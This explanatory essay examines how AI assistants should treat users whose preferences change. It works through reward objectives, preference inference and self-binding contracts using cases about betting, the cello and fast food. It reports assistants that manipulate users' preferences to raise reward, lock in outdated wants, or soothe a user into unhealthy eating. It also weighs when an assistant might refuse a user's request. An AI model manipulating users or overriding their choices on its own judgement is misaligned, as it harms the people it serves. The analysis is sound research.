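Real-time reward adds up how Dana rates each evening at the time. One session comes to −10, two to −6 and three to −2. With four, the total is −10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 2, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant should start prompting her. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to this objective.

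Final reward favours prompting even for a single evening, because Dana judges the session after it has changed her, and she gives it +4. Chatbots are usually trained on a similar objective, since people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Kanwal and Tran also judge a course of change partly by whether the person endorses it at the end. Prompting Dana would meet their standard if endorsement were measured by what she then chose, but not if she were asked and said she wished she had never started. They mention requiring endorsement over a period of time as an alternative.

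The natural shifts objective has an odd result if the assistant meets Dana after the change. On the first evening, the assistant uses her current evaluation, so it prompts her. From the second evening on, it uses the evaluations she would have had without any prompts, so it stops. But if it made a new plan every evening, each evening would count as the first, and it would never stop.

Privileged reward covers the idealised selves that Railton and Yudkowsky describe, and any other single standard a designer trusts. It works if the designer picks the right standard.

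### Comparing selves or requiring them to agree

Adding up real-time rewards can override a preference that Dana never loses. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates an evening without influence at 5 and one with influence at 0. Influence makes them easier to please, and they then rate the same evenings at 25 and 20. They prefer an evening without influence by 5 points both before and after the change. Yet over three evenings, leaving them alone yields 15, while influencing them on the first two and leaving them alone on the third yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing the total therefore favors influencing the person, despite their constant preference against it.

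Carroll and colleagues would respect a person's answer when it stays the same across moments. ParetoUD builds this into an objective. It allows only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every self's reward function, and it rules out a policy if another would score higher under one reward function and no lower under the rest. This doesn't require comparing scores between selves, because each reward function is used only to compare options for the same self.

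The rule can allow some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each career would make Taylor prefer that career, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either one. For Dana, the rule forbids all prompting because her earlier self rates every session −10.

Pettigrew's unhappy parent is a problem for ParetoUD. That person prefers adopting both before and after doing it, so ParetoUD would allow an assistant to encourage adopting, even though their life would be much worse by their own later valuation. Avoiding this result requires comparing how much different selves value their lives, which ParetoUD was designed not to do. The comparison seems reasonable when 120 and 12 stand for how well someone thinks their life is going, but much less reasonable when the numbers come from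 how often Dana opens an app.

### Why long plans favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about maximizing the sum of real-time rewards. It applies when there are finitely many states and only two reward functions, nothing happens at random, and the AI can cause an irreversible change in the person. If the plan is long enough, every best policy causes the change whenever the person's average reward afterward, by their new standards, can be higher than any average they could have had without it, by their old standards.

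This is because the loss from causing the change is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating. Dana's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the same arithmetic applies for as long as the assistant keeps prompting her. If her first session were worth −1,000 instead of −10, prompting would still produce a net gain after 252 sessions, or a little over eight months of evenings.

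Shorter plans don't solve the problem, because they rule out only influence that takes many steps or is slow to bring a reward. Some influence works at once and causes harm only later. A misleading headline, for example, can get a click but make the reader trust the website less. A system that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account, which is one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. An assistant that considers one evening at a time would never start Dana's habit, but if she began using the assistant after she had changed, it would keep the habit going.

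### Locking in a preference

Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but this seems to protect people from influence only if the AI learns their preferences before they change. If the assistant meets Dana before the change, it leaves her alone, but if it learns what she wants afterward, it treats +4 as permanently correct. Suppose her phone then breaks, and after a few evenings without prompts she goes back to rating a session −10. The assistant would ignore her new view and prompt her until she changed again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the assistant's record every few months might not help, because each update would record the preference that its own prompts had maintained.

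An assistant with the same objective can also turn people against the preferences it follows. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant gets him to become one, he will hate it. If the assistant is judged by his initial ambition, it should still keep him writing.

An assistant can hold someone back by learning too slowly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI. Each AI keeps a running average of its user's values, and the user's values drift towards that average. Experience also pulls the user towards values that suit current conditions.

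This example leaves out the social influence and random variation in their model. Suppose Dana's values are at 0 on some scale when her circumstances change, and 1 would now suit her better. Each month, experience moves her values a tenth of the way to 1, the assistant pulls them three-tenths of the way back towards its estimate of them, and that estimate moves a twentieth of the way towards her current values. After a year, her values have reached about 0.31, compared with 0.72 without the assistant.

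She would get to 1 eventually. But if her circumstances kept changing at a steady rate, she would end up permanently seven times as far behind them as she would without the assistant. These numbers are invented, and Tomašev and colleagues studied only simulated users. Their simulations suggest that an AI whose pull on its users never adapts can keep individuals and groups attached to values that no longer suit them. Users might not notice, since the researchers assume that people trust an assistant that agrees with them.

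### The same numbers for the cello and the betting

The activity in the example could be betting or playing the cello. Before she started betting, Dana would have hated the idea of gambling her savings away in bed, and now she opens the app every time it sends a notification. The cello was unpleasant to practise at first, and now she looks forward to playing it. The states, actions, transitions and payoffs are the same in both cases, so each of the eight objectives gives the same result for both. An assistant that used ParetoUD would protect Dana from the app, but it would also never encourage her to practise the cello.

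Carroll and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of cases. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa when she is tired and wants to be left alone, and once she has energy she is glad of the nudges. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so no objective that uses only the numbers can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, as many people would want.

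One could object that the numbers must be incomplete, because Dana disowns her betting and her later reward function should therefore give it less than +4. Carroll and colleagues reply that a model will rarely collect everything that matters. Current methods for learning rewards also pick up moods, mistakes and passing urges along with preferences. This reply is strong when a model learns only from choices, because Dana makes both choices equally often.

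It is weaker when the model can ask Dana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, and suggest that future versions should allow this. Dana might then give −50 to becoming someone who bets and +5 to becoming someone who plays, which would distinguish the two cases. But she would have to give those ratings at a particular time, and Frankfurt's willing addict would rate his own change highly once it had happened.

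*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, similarly holds that an AI should choose which of someone's preferences to follow based on why they differ. A later judgment may deserve more trust if the person has thought the matter through, and less if they have stopped considering some of the information in front of them.

### How much a general rule can settle

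Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives are flawed. Some reward the AI for influencing people in ways they may not want, and others are so cautious that they often allow the AI only to do nothing. In these examples, the AI knows every reward function and how each action will change it, so better knowledge of what people want would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. Designers will have to either help only where the benefit is unambiguous, which often means not helping, or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

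Doing nothing isn't always neutral either. In the worked example, Dana changes back as soon as the assistant stops prompting her, but in real life the betting company would keep sending notifications. If the assistant counts those notifications as part of what happens without it, the natural shifts objective follows preferences that the company helped create. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice.

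Carroll and colleagues nonetheless remain "cautiously optimistic". They think AI assistants might reach acceptable compromises, as people often do. People help friends and relatives whose preferences are changing, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose preferences should count. Societies also make collective decisions, despite proofs that no method of combining different people's preferences can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

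The comparison with friends is encouraging, but it assumes the assistant is on Dana's side. A friend who talked her into trying the cello would have had little to gain from her spending more evenings on it. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies develop AI systems under strong economic pressures, which often conflict with users' wellbeing.

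## Telling endorsed growth from captured wants in a person's data

Dana practises as often as she bets, so a record of how often she does each can't distinguish her two new habits. A personal preference model could collect much more, such as when she bets, how she feels the next morning and what she has done to stop. But the extra data will help only if the model also assumes something about how her behaviour relates to what she wants.

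### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function is consistent with them if it is paired with a planner that would produce the same actions whatever the person wanted.

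Several different explanations therefore fit Dana's betting perfectly. She may want to bet and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to avoid betting but reliably do the opposite. Or she may have no preference and bet as a reflex. For example, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will bet 70% of the time with β at 1 and a utility of 0.85. It makes the same prediction with β at −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, and a utility of −0.85.

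Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out even the absurd-sounding idea that Dana does the opposite of what she wants. Reversing both the wants and the flaws in any account of her produces an account of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. The crude explanations are also likely to be simpler than the true one, because a realistic description of human biases is long. This part of the argument depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" computer language, and nobody has fully defined "reasonable". Watching Dana for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her behaviour perfectly.

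The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which helps settle what counts as a mistake and can't itself come from observation. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. A friend who hears that Dana has deleted the app four times concludes that she is struggling to stop, not that she enjoys deleting apps. Designers would also dismiss the strangest explanations. But someone has to build into the model the possibility that a person wants to stop and fails, and decide what would count as evidence of it.

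Even when people make no mistakes, their choices don't fully reveal their reasons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only differences in value between options. Without further restrictions, an observer can't work out someone's rewards, beliefs and patience separately. Dana might bet because she loves the excitement, because she expects to win or because she cares little about next month.

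Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misperceive what happens to them. Suppose a game pays out 20% of the time, and a player notices every win but mistakes a quarter of her losses for wins. She perceives a 40% win rate (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), so she acts exactly like a player who perceives results correctly in a game that pays out 40% of the time. Someone who sees only their choices cannot tell the two players apart. A preference model with access to Dana's betting account would have an advantage, because the account records how often she really won.

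Sometimes an observer can learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which people disregard bad results more as their confidence grows. If an observer makes an option fail many times in a row, a person with this bias keeps choosing it, while an unbiased person gives up. This test can miss a fixed misperception that doesn't depend on confidence. Nobody should rig Dana's bets to see whether she stops, but a model could try gentler interventions with her agreement.

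### Building a flaw into the model

One normative assumption is that people are present-biased. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used it to infer preferences from short walks around a simple map in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The map has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a little later, and the walker divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly they favour the present. A naive walker sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker expects that they would go in, so they take a longer route that avoids the shop.

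The program compares many combinations of wants, beliefs and degrees of present bias, and gives more weight to those more likely to have produced the walk. In one test, the walker ate donuts on two trips out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. The program calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred that the walker preferred donuts, and had to treat the café trip as random noise.

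With this kind of inference, one night when Dana leaves her phone in the kitchen would be more informative than several nights when she bets. She goes out of her way to avoid the betting app, as the walker did to avoid the donut shop, but she has never put her cello out of reach to stop herself playing it.

Such detours are still ambiguous. When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, people who didn't know what the walker believed often suggested that the walker had made a simple mistake, such as heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Dana's phone may likewise have been in the kitchen because it was charging.

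Knowing that someone is present-biased may not be enough to work out what is best for them. Dana's plan at breakfast conflicts with her choice at midnight, so an observer also has to decide which of the two to call best. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that when people discount the future in a way that causes such reversals, an observer generally can't learn enough about their rewards from their behaviour to identify the best policy for them.

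Beginners are also difficult for these methods, which usually assume that people are already fairly good at getting what they want. In her first weeks with the cello, Dana was still learning how to practise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still improving. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

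### An impulsive part and a reflective part

Another approach treats the user as two selves. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

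In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive part, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective part remains interested with probability q. An item is worth v to it while it is interested and nothing afterwards, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else. Once a session has started,

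average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose that a short cello piece and a bet are each worth 1.8 to Dana while she is interested, and that W is 1. For the cello, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so she plays ten pieces on average and gains 8. For betting, q is 0.8 and p is 5/6, so she places ten bets on average, of which her reflective part wants only five, and she ends up 1 worse off. A log would contain ten items for each activity.

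The model explains why Dana stays on the app too long better than it explains why she opens it. In the model, the reflective part normally decides whether to start a session, and it would refuse one worth −1. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for content that reaches people without their seeking it, such as a video embedded in a friend's message, and a notification might work similarly. But this doesn't explain the nights when Dana reinstalls the app herself. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is another normative assumption. Infante and his colleagues, who deny that there is a rational agent inside each of us, would presumably reject it.

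A reflective user could try to teach the system by ignoring what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes when the system is trying to maximise engagement. Suppose Dana opens a video app for cello lessons, which are worth 10 each to her. The app prefers to show her football clips, which are worth 8 but hold people's attention for longer. If she refuses a clip, she loses 8 now in the hope of getting lessons later. When other users' tastes push the system strongly towards clips, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks further ahead than

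10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations

If the clips were worth 9.5, she would need to look 20 recommendations ahead. A less patient user watches whatever the app offers, so their data looks like that of someone who prefers football. A feed full of football is therefore weak evidence that the user wants football.

Shirali finds that a slightly inconvenient way to object would make this easier. If clips held Dana's attention for twice as long as lessons, and pressing a "not interested" button lowered her utility by 1, she would need to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead. The calculation assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system knows their strategies, so real users may find it harder. But the result gives a reason to look for actions that inconvenience people and bring no immediate reward, such as setting a limit.

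### Seven signals

A model that looks for captured wants must not flag other strong wants as captured. The table shows how seven possible signals might look for Dana and three more invented users. Ruth took up running at 45 and is training for a marathon. Sam became a father three months ago. Victor has smoked for thirty years, knows the risks and has no wish to stop. In this example, all three would stand by these wants on reflection, so Dana's betting is the only captured want in the group.

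| Signal | Dana's cello | Dana's betting | Ruth's running | Sam's baby | Victor's smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-set limits | None | Set, then removed | Set, to protect a knee | None | None |
| Regret afterwards | Rare | Most mornings | When injured | On bad nights | None |
| Dependence on cues | Weak | Strong | Weak | Very strong | Strong |
| Enjoyment over time | Rising | Falling | Mixed | Up and down | Steady |
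| Judgement across moods | Steady | Wavers at midnight | Steady | Varies with sleep | Steady |
| Loss of other pursuits | Some | Some | Many | Nearly all | Few |
| Reaction to learning how it began | Amused | Angry | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved |

Self-set limits have the best experimental support, since most people given a tool for limiting their phone use in Allcott and colleagues' study kept using the tool. But Ruth also limits her mileage, because she wants to keep running. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a gym experiment in which about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Accepting a contract had little to do with whether people's preferences were inconsistent over time. Some people may accept such offers without thinking much about them.

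The absence of a limit is even less informative. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used a voluntary limit. In a separate study of around 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites, messages about limits raised the share who set one from 0.08% to 0.71%.

It also matters who suggested the limit. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly prompted some new customers of a Finnish gambling operator to set one. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* reports that, among the customers they didn't prompt, those who set a limit anyway spent more than those who didn't. It also found that people who kept changing their limits were more likely to ban themselves from gambling later. A limit that someone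 had to set is weaker evidence. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* notes that online gamblers in much of Europe typically have to set one, though they can make it as high as they like. Dana's four deletions are better evidence than a limit she entered when she opened her account.

Regret is easier to collect, because people can report it when asked. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes that people give more weight to an item's lasting value when they rate it than when they choose it. Suppose Dana's choices give lasting value a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7, while her ratings give them 0.8 and 0.2. If the cello has a lasting value of 8 and a temptation of 6, and betting has 1 and 9, both score 6.6 when she chooses. When she rates them, the cello scores 7.6 and betting scores 2.6.

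Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing ratings with session length. With the numbers in the earlier example, Dana would be best off after her longest evenings of practice and worst off after her longest nights of betting. The researchers also suggest asking people how much time they had wanted to spend.

However, regret can depend on the result rather than the want. Dana may be cheerful on the mornings after she wins, so the model should ask on those mornings too. Ruth regrets running when her knee swells, and Sam may say at four in the morning that having a child was a mistake. Victor has no regrets, but a smoker who regretted every cigarette might hide it to avoid a lecture. If Owen, the young man whose church condemns his desire for men, rated his evenings on the dating app, his shame would lower every rating.

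A model could test whether a want depends on a cue by removing the cue. If Dana's betting falls from 70% of nights to 30% when the notifications stop, the notifications probably explain much of it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding breaks to a feed, because people who leave as soon as they reach one had probably been staying on impulse. But an endorsed want can also depend on a cue, and few depend on one as much as Sam's want to get out of bed when the baby cries. How people treat the cue is better evidence than how strongly they respond to it. Sam bought a baby monitor so that he would never miss a cry, and Victor keeps his ashtray on the table and likes seeing it there, but Dana would be glad if the notifications never came back.

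A model could use enjoyment to tell the cello from the betting if enjoyment of the cello rose and enjoyment of the betting fell. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly AI, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. But Sam might show the same pattern during three months of broken sleep, enjoying his days less while becoming more attached to his child. Many of Ruth's training runs are unpleasant from start to finish. Victor still enjoys his cigarettes, but so do many smokers who are desperate to quit, and a model that relied on enjoyment would mistake their craving for a want they endorse.

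To check whether a preference is stable across moods, the model has to ask the same question at different times, such as at breakfast, late at night, after a win and after an argument. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that behavioural data contain too many fast, emotional reactions, and recommends measuring what people do, prefer and value separately. If Dana rejects betting whenever she is calm and wavers only when she is about to bet, that is fairly strong evidence that she doesn't endorse her want to bet. But a low mood can make everything seem unappealing. If she dismisses the cello and her friends on the same evening, her answers are better evidence of her mood than of how much she values them. Stable answers can also mislead. John seems to have been quite settled about drinking before he tried living without it.

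The loss of other pursuits is probably the worst of the seven signals when used alone. It would flag Sam first, as Henden's warning about new babies implies, since he has given up nearly everything he did before. It would then flag Ruth, who now sees little of her friends. It might miss Dana's betting, because she bets in bed when she would otherwise be asleep, and it would miss any smoker who can smoke without giving up other activities. A model could instead check whether the person would give up the same things again. Sam misses his choir but would still choose the baby, while Dana would not give up her savings for another year of betting.

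People's reactions to learning where a want came from provide information that the other signals don't. Dana is angry when she sees how many of her bets follow a notification. Sam doesn't love his child any less for knowing that hormones affect how parents feel. But people can be angry at a company without rejecting what it sells. Victor might be furious about old tobacco advertising and still smoke. The reaction also depends on which parts of the history the model presents. If it showed Ruth only that her running watch rewards unbroken streaks, and left out the friend who first took her running, she might think less of a want she had good reason to keep.

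### How much a flag is worth

Even a signal that usually points the right way can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20% of users' new wants are captured, and that people set limits on 60% of captured wants and on 10% of the others. Among 1,000 new wants, 200 are captured, and 120 of those have limits. Of the other 800, 80 have limits. If a model flags every want with a limit, the probability that a flagged want is captured is

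(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

So 40% of the flags would be wrong, including the one on Ruth's running. The model would also miss 80 of the 200 captured wants. If only 5% of new wants were captured, just 24% of the same signal's flags would be right.

Few gamblers use limits, so a model that relies on limits to flag captured wants can miss most of them. Suppose people set limits on only 3% of captured wants and 0.5% of the others. The ratio is still six to one, so 60% of the flags would still be right, but the model would miss 97% of the captured wants.

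A second signal helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose people regret 70% of captured wants and 20% of others, whether or not they set limits. If someone has set limits on a want, regretting it then raises the probability that it is captured from 60% to 84%. But someone who is strict with themselves may both set limits and feel guilty easily. If people regretted 60% of the uncaptured wants they set limits on, regret would raise the probability only from 60% to about 64%. A model that combined seven signals as if they were independent would be far too confident.

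All of these figures are invented, and a real model would need to estimate them from people whose wants are already known to be captured or not. Auer and Griffiths (2022) tried something similar for gambling in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*. They matched the account records of 1,287 online casino players with their answers to questions about problem gambling, to find out which patterns of play predicted the answers. An algorithm trained this way learns to predict what people report, so it would reproduce the mistakes of players who deny having a problem, as well as the questionnaire's definition of a problem. The choice of questions supplies the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

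### Asking people while they scroll

A model may learn more by asking people directly, if they are willing to keep answering. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users tell Compass what they want to see more of or avoid, and it asks them about their preferences as they watch. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding video games to the list of things to avoid. It steers the feed by searching for, watching and liking suitable videos in the background, and it can insert or remove videos directly.

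In a field study, 15 people used the extension over 10 days, for up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had the full version. The other seven had a version that let them state the same kinds of preference, but they had to remember to update them and to press a button when their feed drifted. With the full version, 49.3% of the videos matched what people had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% with the other version. People with the full version refined their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one refinement in total, an average of 0.14 each, and one of them forgot that the system existed.

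The difference in refinements is good evidence that people will correct a model's picture of them if prompted at a convenient moment. The difference in videos is less surprising, because only the full version kept adjusting the feed automatically. Neither result shows whether people still endorsed their choices weeks later. The sample was small and came from a university population through personal contacts, and participants used the extension only on desktop computers. Ten days is also too short to rule out a novelty effect.

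The "avoid" preferences matter most for captured wants, and the two versions showed no significant difference on these, perhaps partly because both hid unwanted videos automatically. A more serious limitation is that people mostly named topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom mentioned compulsive use. Barua and colleagues suspect that questions inside a feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. Dana might spend ten days teaching such a system which cello videos she likes without mentioning the betting.

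## Acting on the distinction without imposing the model's values

If a personal preference model estimates that Dana's desire to bet is probably captured, someone still has to decide what the model should do about it. An estimate that is right 60% of the time might justify asking Dana a question, but hardly justifies locking an app.

How sure the model needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that asking Dana about a captured want does 5 units of good, while asking about a want she endorses wastes 1 unit of her patience. Refusing to help with a captured want does 10 units of good, but refusing to help with an endorsed one does 30 units of harm. A response is worth making when the probability that the want is captured exceeds

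harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + good if right)

The threshold for asking is 1/6, or about 17%, and the threshold for refusing is 30/40, or 75%. At 60%, the model should ask but not refuse.

Someone has to choose these numbers. A designer who thought it mattered little if a machine overruled someone might change the 30 to a 3, which would lower the threshold for refusing to 23%. So a model can impose its designer's values on Dana even if its estimate of what she wants is perfectly accurate.

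### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues give an example of a user who makes conflicting requests. Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

In their continuation of the story, developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the original instruction might be horrified.

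She could be asking for fast food for several reasons. If she is craving chips after a bad day, she would probably stand by her earlier instruction. If her doctor has told her that she has recovered, the reason for the instruction no longer applies. She may also have decided, after a month of steamed vegetables, that she would rather eat burgers even if it shortens her life.

The assistant can often respond without knowing which of these is true. The table lists six responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

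| Response | What the assistant does | Whose judgement it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Record both wants | Orders the food and keeps both the instruction and the request on file | Alice's at the time of the request |
| Ask in a calm moment | Orders the food and asks next morning whether the instruction still stands | Alice's when calm, and the designer's about what counts as calm |
| Show her the pattern | Tells her she has ordered fast food nine times this month, mostly after working late | Alice's, informed by facts the assistant selected |
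| Apply her limits | Allows one order a week, because she chose that number | Alice's when she set the limit |
| Delay | Places the order in 20 minutes unless she cancels | Alice's 20 minutes later, and that of whoever chose the delay |
| Refuse | Doesn't place the order | Alice's earlier judgement if she asked for refusals, otherwise the designer's |

Even the mild responses can go wrong. If the assistant asked Alice every morning whether she really wanted to eat like this, she would soon learn to give whatever answer stopped the questions. She will also see her nine evenings of fast food differently if the assistant adds that she cooked on the other twenty-one.

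The ranking of the responses isn't fixed either. Alice may find a weekly limit she set herself less intrusive than a chart she never asked for. A refusal also matters more when the assistant controls more of her life. If it only places her orders, she can phone the restaurant when it refuses, but if it also controls her bank card, she may have no way to pay.

Strict responses don't always work better than mild ones. *Appointments* (2021) describes a trial of ways to get men tested for HIV. About half the men wanted a financial commitment device, but 59% of those who signed up for one never went to the clinic and lost their money. Among men who wanted the device, giving them an appointment was nearly twice as effective, and adding the device to an appointment made almost no difference. Getting tested is a single task that people put off, whereas a craving keeps coming back, so the result may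 not carry over to Alice or Dana. It is still a reason to try something like a standing dinner delivery before penalties.

*SwitchTube* (2026) describes a related problem with software for controlling one's own screen time. A restriction that is too easy to override may not work, but one that is too strict may frustrate users and lead them to abandon the tool. The phone limits that most people kept in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were in between, because changes to them took effect only the next day.

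### Binding oneself in advance

Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests is a simple Ulysses contract. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* recounts the story behind the name. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he stays bound even if he begs them to release him.

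In psychiatry, such a contract is called a self-binding directive. People use it to consent in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse in a crisis. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, the person signs it with the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder who had explained their views in a British survey. Of these, 82% supported self-binding and 12% rejected it. Among the supporters, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One supporter had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, and said this "gives back the power to me".

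The argument for following the earlier self is that she often knows both states. Many of the supporters had been through severe episodes and knew what they would say in the next one. Dana has been through many midnights and the mornings after, so at breakfast she can foresee how she will feel that night. At midnight she also knows what the morning will be like, but that knowledge seems to have little influence on her.

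One argument for following the present self is that she has to live under the restriction and may know something her earlier self didn't. Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding, 40% said that their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. One wrote, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". Another described being happy and productive when manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to treatment in that state. *Addressing Akrasia in Childhood, Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Survivors* similarly argues that when patients don't follow medical advice, their choices may reflect deeply felt values that favour the short term rather than a lack of discipline.

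The survey supports self-binding for bipolar disorder better than for cravings. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. But advocates of Ulysses contracts have also proposed them for drug addiction, and usually intend them to hold even when the person is probably legally competent. Dana can explain the odds at midnight, and Alice can say exactly why she wants a burger, so the case for holding either of them to an earlier decision has to rest on what they have learned about themselves. That seems to justify only a contract they can get out of.

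### Expiry dates, cooling-off periods and ways out

A well-designed contract would let Dana out if she had changed her mind but not if she only had a craving. Suppose she asks her assistant to block betting deposits for 90 days, then asks it to lift the block on 63 of those nights. The contract would be useless if the assistant agreed every time.

Suppose the assistant lifts the block only if Dana confirms the request the next morning, and that after a craving there is a 5% chance she will. The block then has a 0.95^63, or about 4%, chance of surviving 63 independent attempts. If she has to confirm on two separate mornings, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of succeeding, and the block has about an 85% chance of surviving all 63. But if Dana had changed her mind and would confirm on 95% of mornings, a single attempt would succeed about 90% of the time, so the extra morning is only a small burden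 on someone who has changed her mind. Real mornings aren't independent, since a bad week can affect several of them, so it may help to space the confirmations out.

An expiry date limits how long a decision made on one day can bind a person afterward. Some respondents in the British survey worried that they would change their minds and forget to update a directive. Alice's instruction could lapse after three months unless she renewed it, ideally on a quiet morning. It could also end as soon as the reason for it disappeared, so a letter from her doctor would release her without a cooling-off period.

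Someone also has to decide when the contract applies. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch people who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). One person's directive allowed for a bit of excitement, but it was hard to tell when excitement was the start of a manic episode. In another case, a woman warned staff that her sister was getting ill. They replied that they had seen nothing wrong the day before, but within weeks it was clear that the warning was right.

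van Melle and colleagues recommend involving a trusted person and updating the directive after reviewing any compulsory care. Some members of the team have also proposed a faster legal procedure, because a crisis can develop within days and the current one takes much longer. The trusted person and the psychiatrist would apply together to put the directive into effect. A judge would then hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. Dana's assistant could follow the same principle by reporting what it had noticed to a friend she had chosen, and leaving it to the friend to talk to her before any block took effect.

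But a trusted person can also be part of the problem. One respondent who rejected self-binding in the British survey described their family as very controlling. Owen, whose church condemns his desire for men, might choose his pastor as his trusted person. He could sign a contract that blocks the dating app, confirm it every morning and renew it every three months. The same terms that protect Dana from her cravings would then help Owen suppress his desire out of shame. Because the contract expires regularly, he would at least have chances to let it lapse.

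### When protection obstructs change

Ammann, who judges a change of values by the process that produced it, argues that obstructing a legitimate change is itself a harm. To answer the possible objection that leaving people as they are takes nothing from them, she imagines a society that systematically stops its members from pursuing values they are trying to acquire. Most people would call that society authoritarian, because it would subject its members to arbitrary power and deny them a say in who they become.

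She adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should act on their best current understanding while protecting their freedom to revise it. She also asks us to choose the rules of a society without knowing our place in it. Each of us would presumably want to keep the freedom to change.

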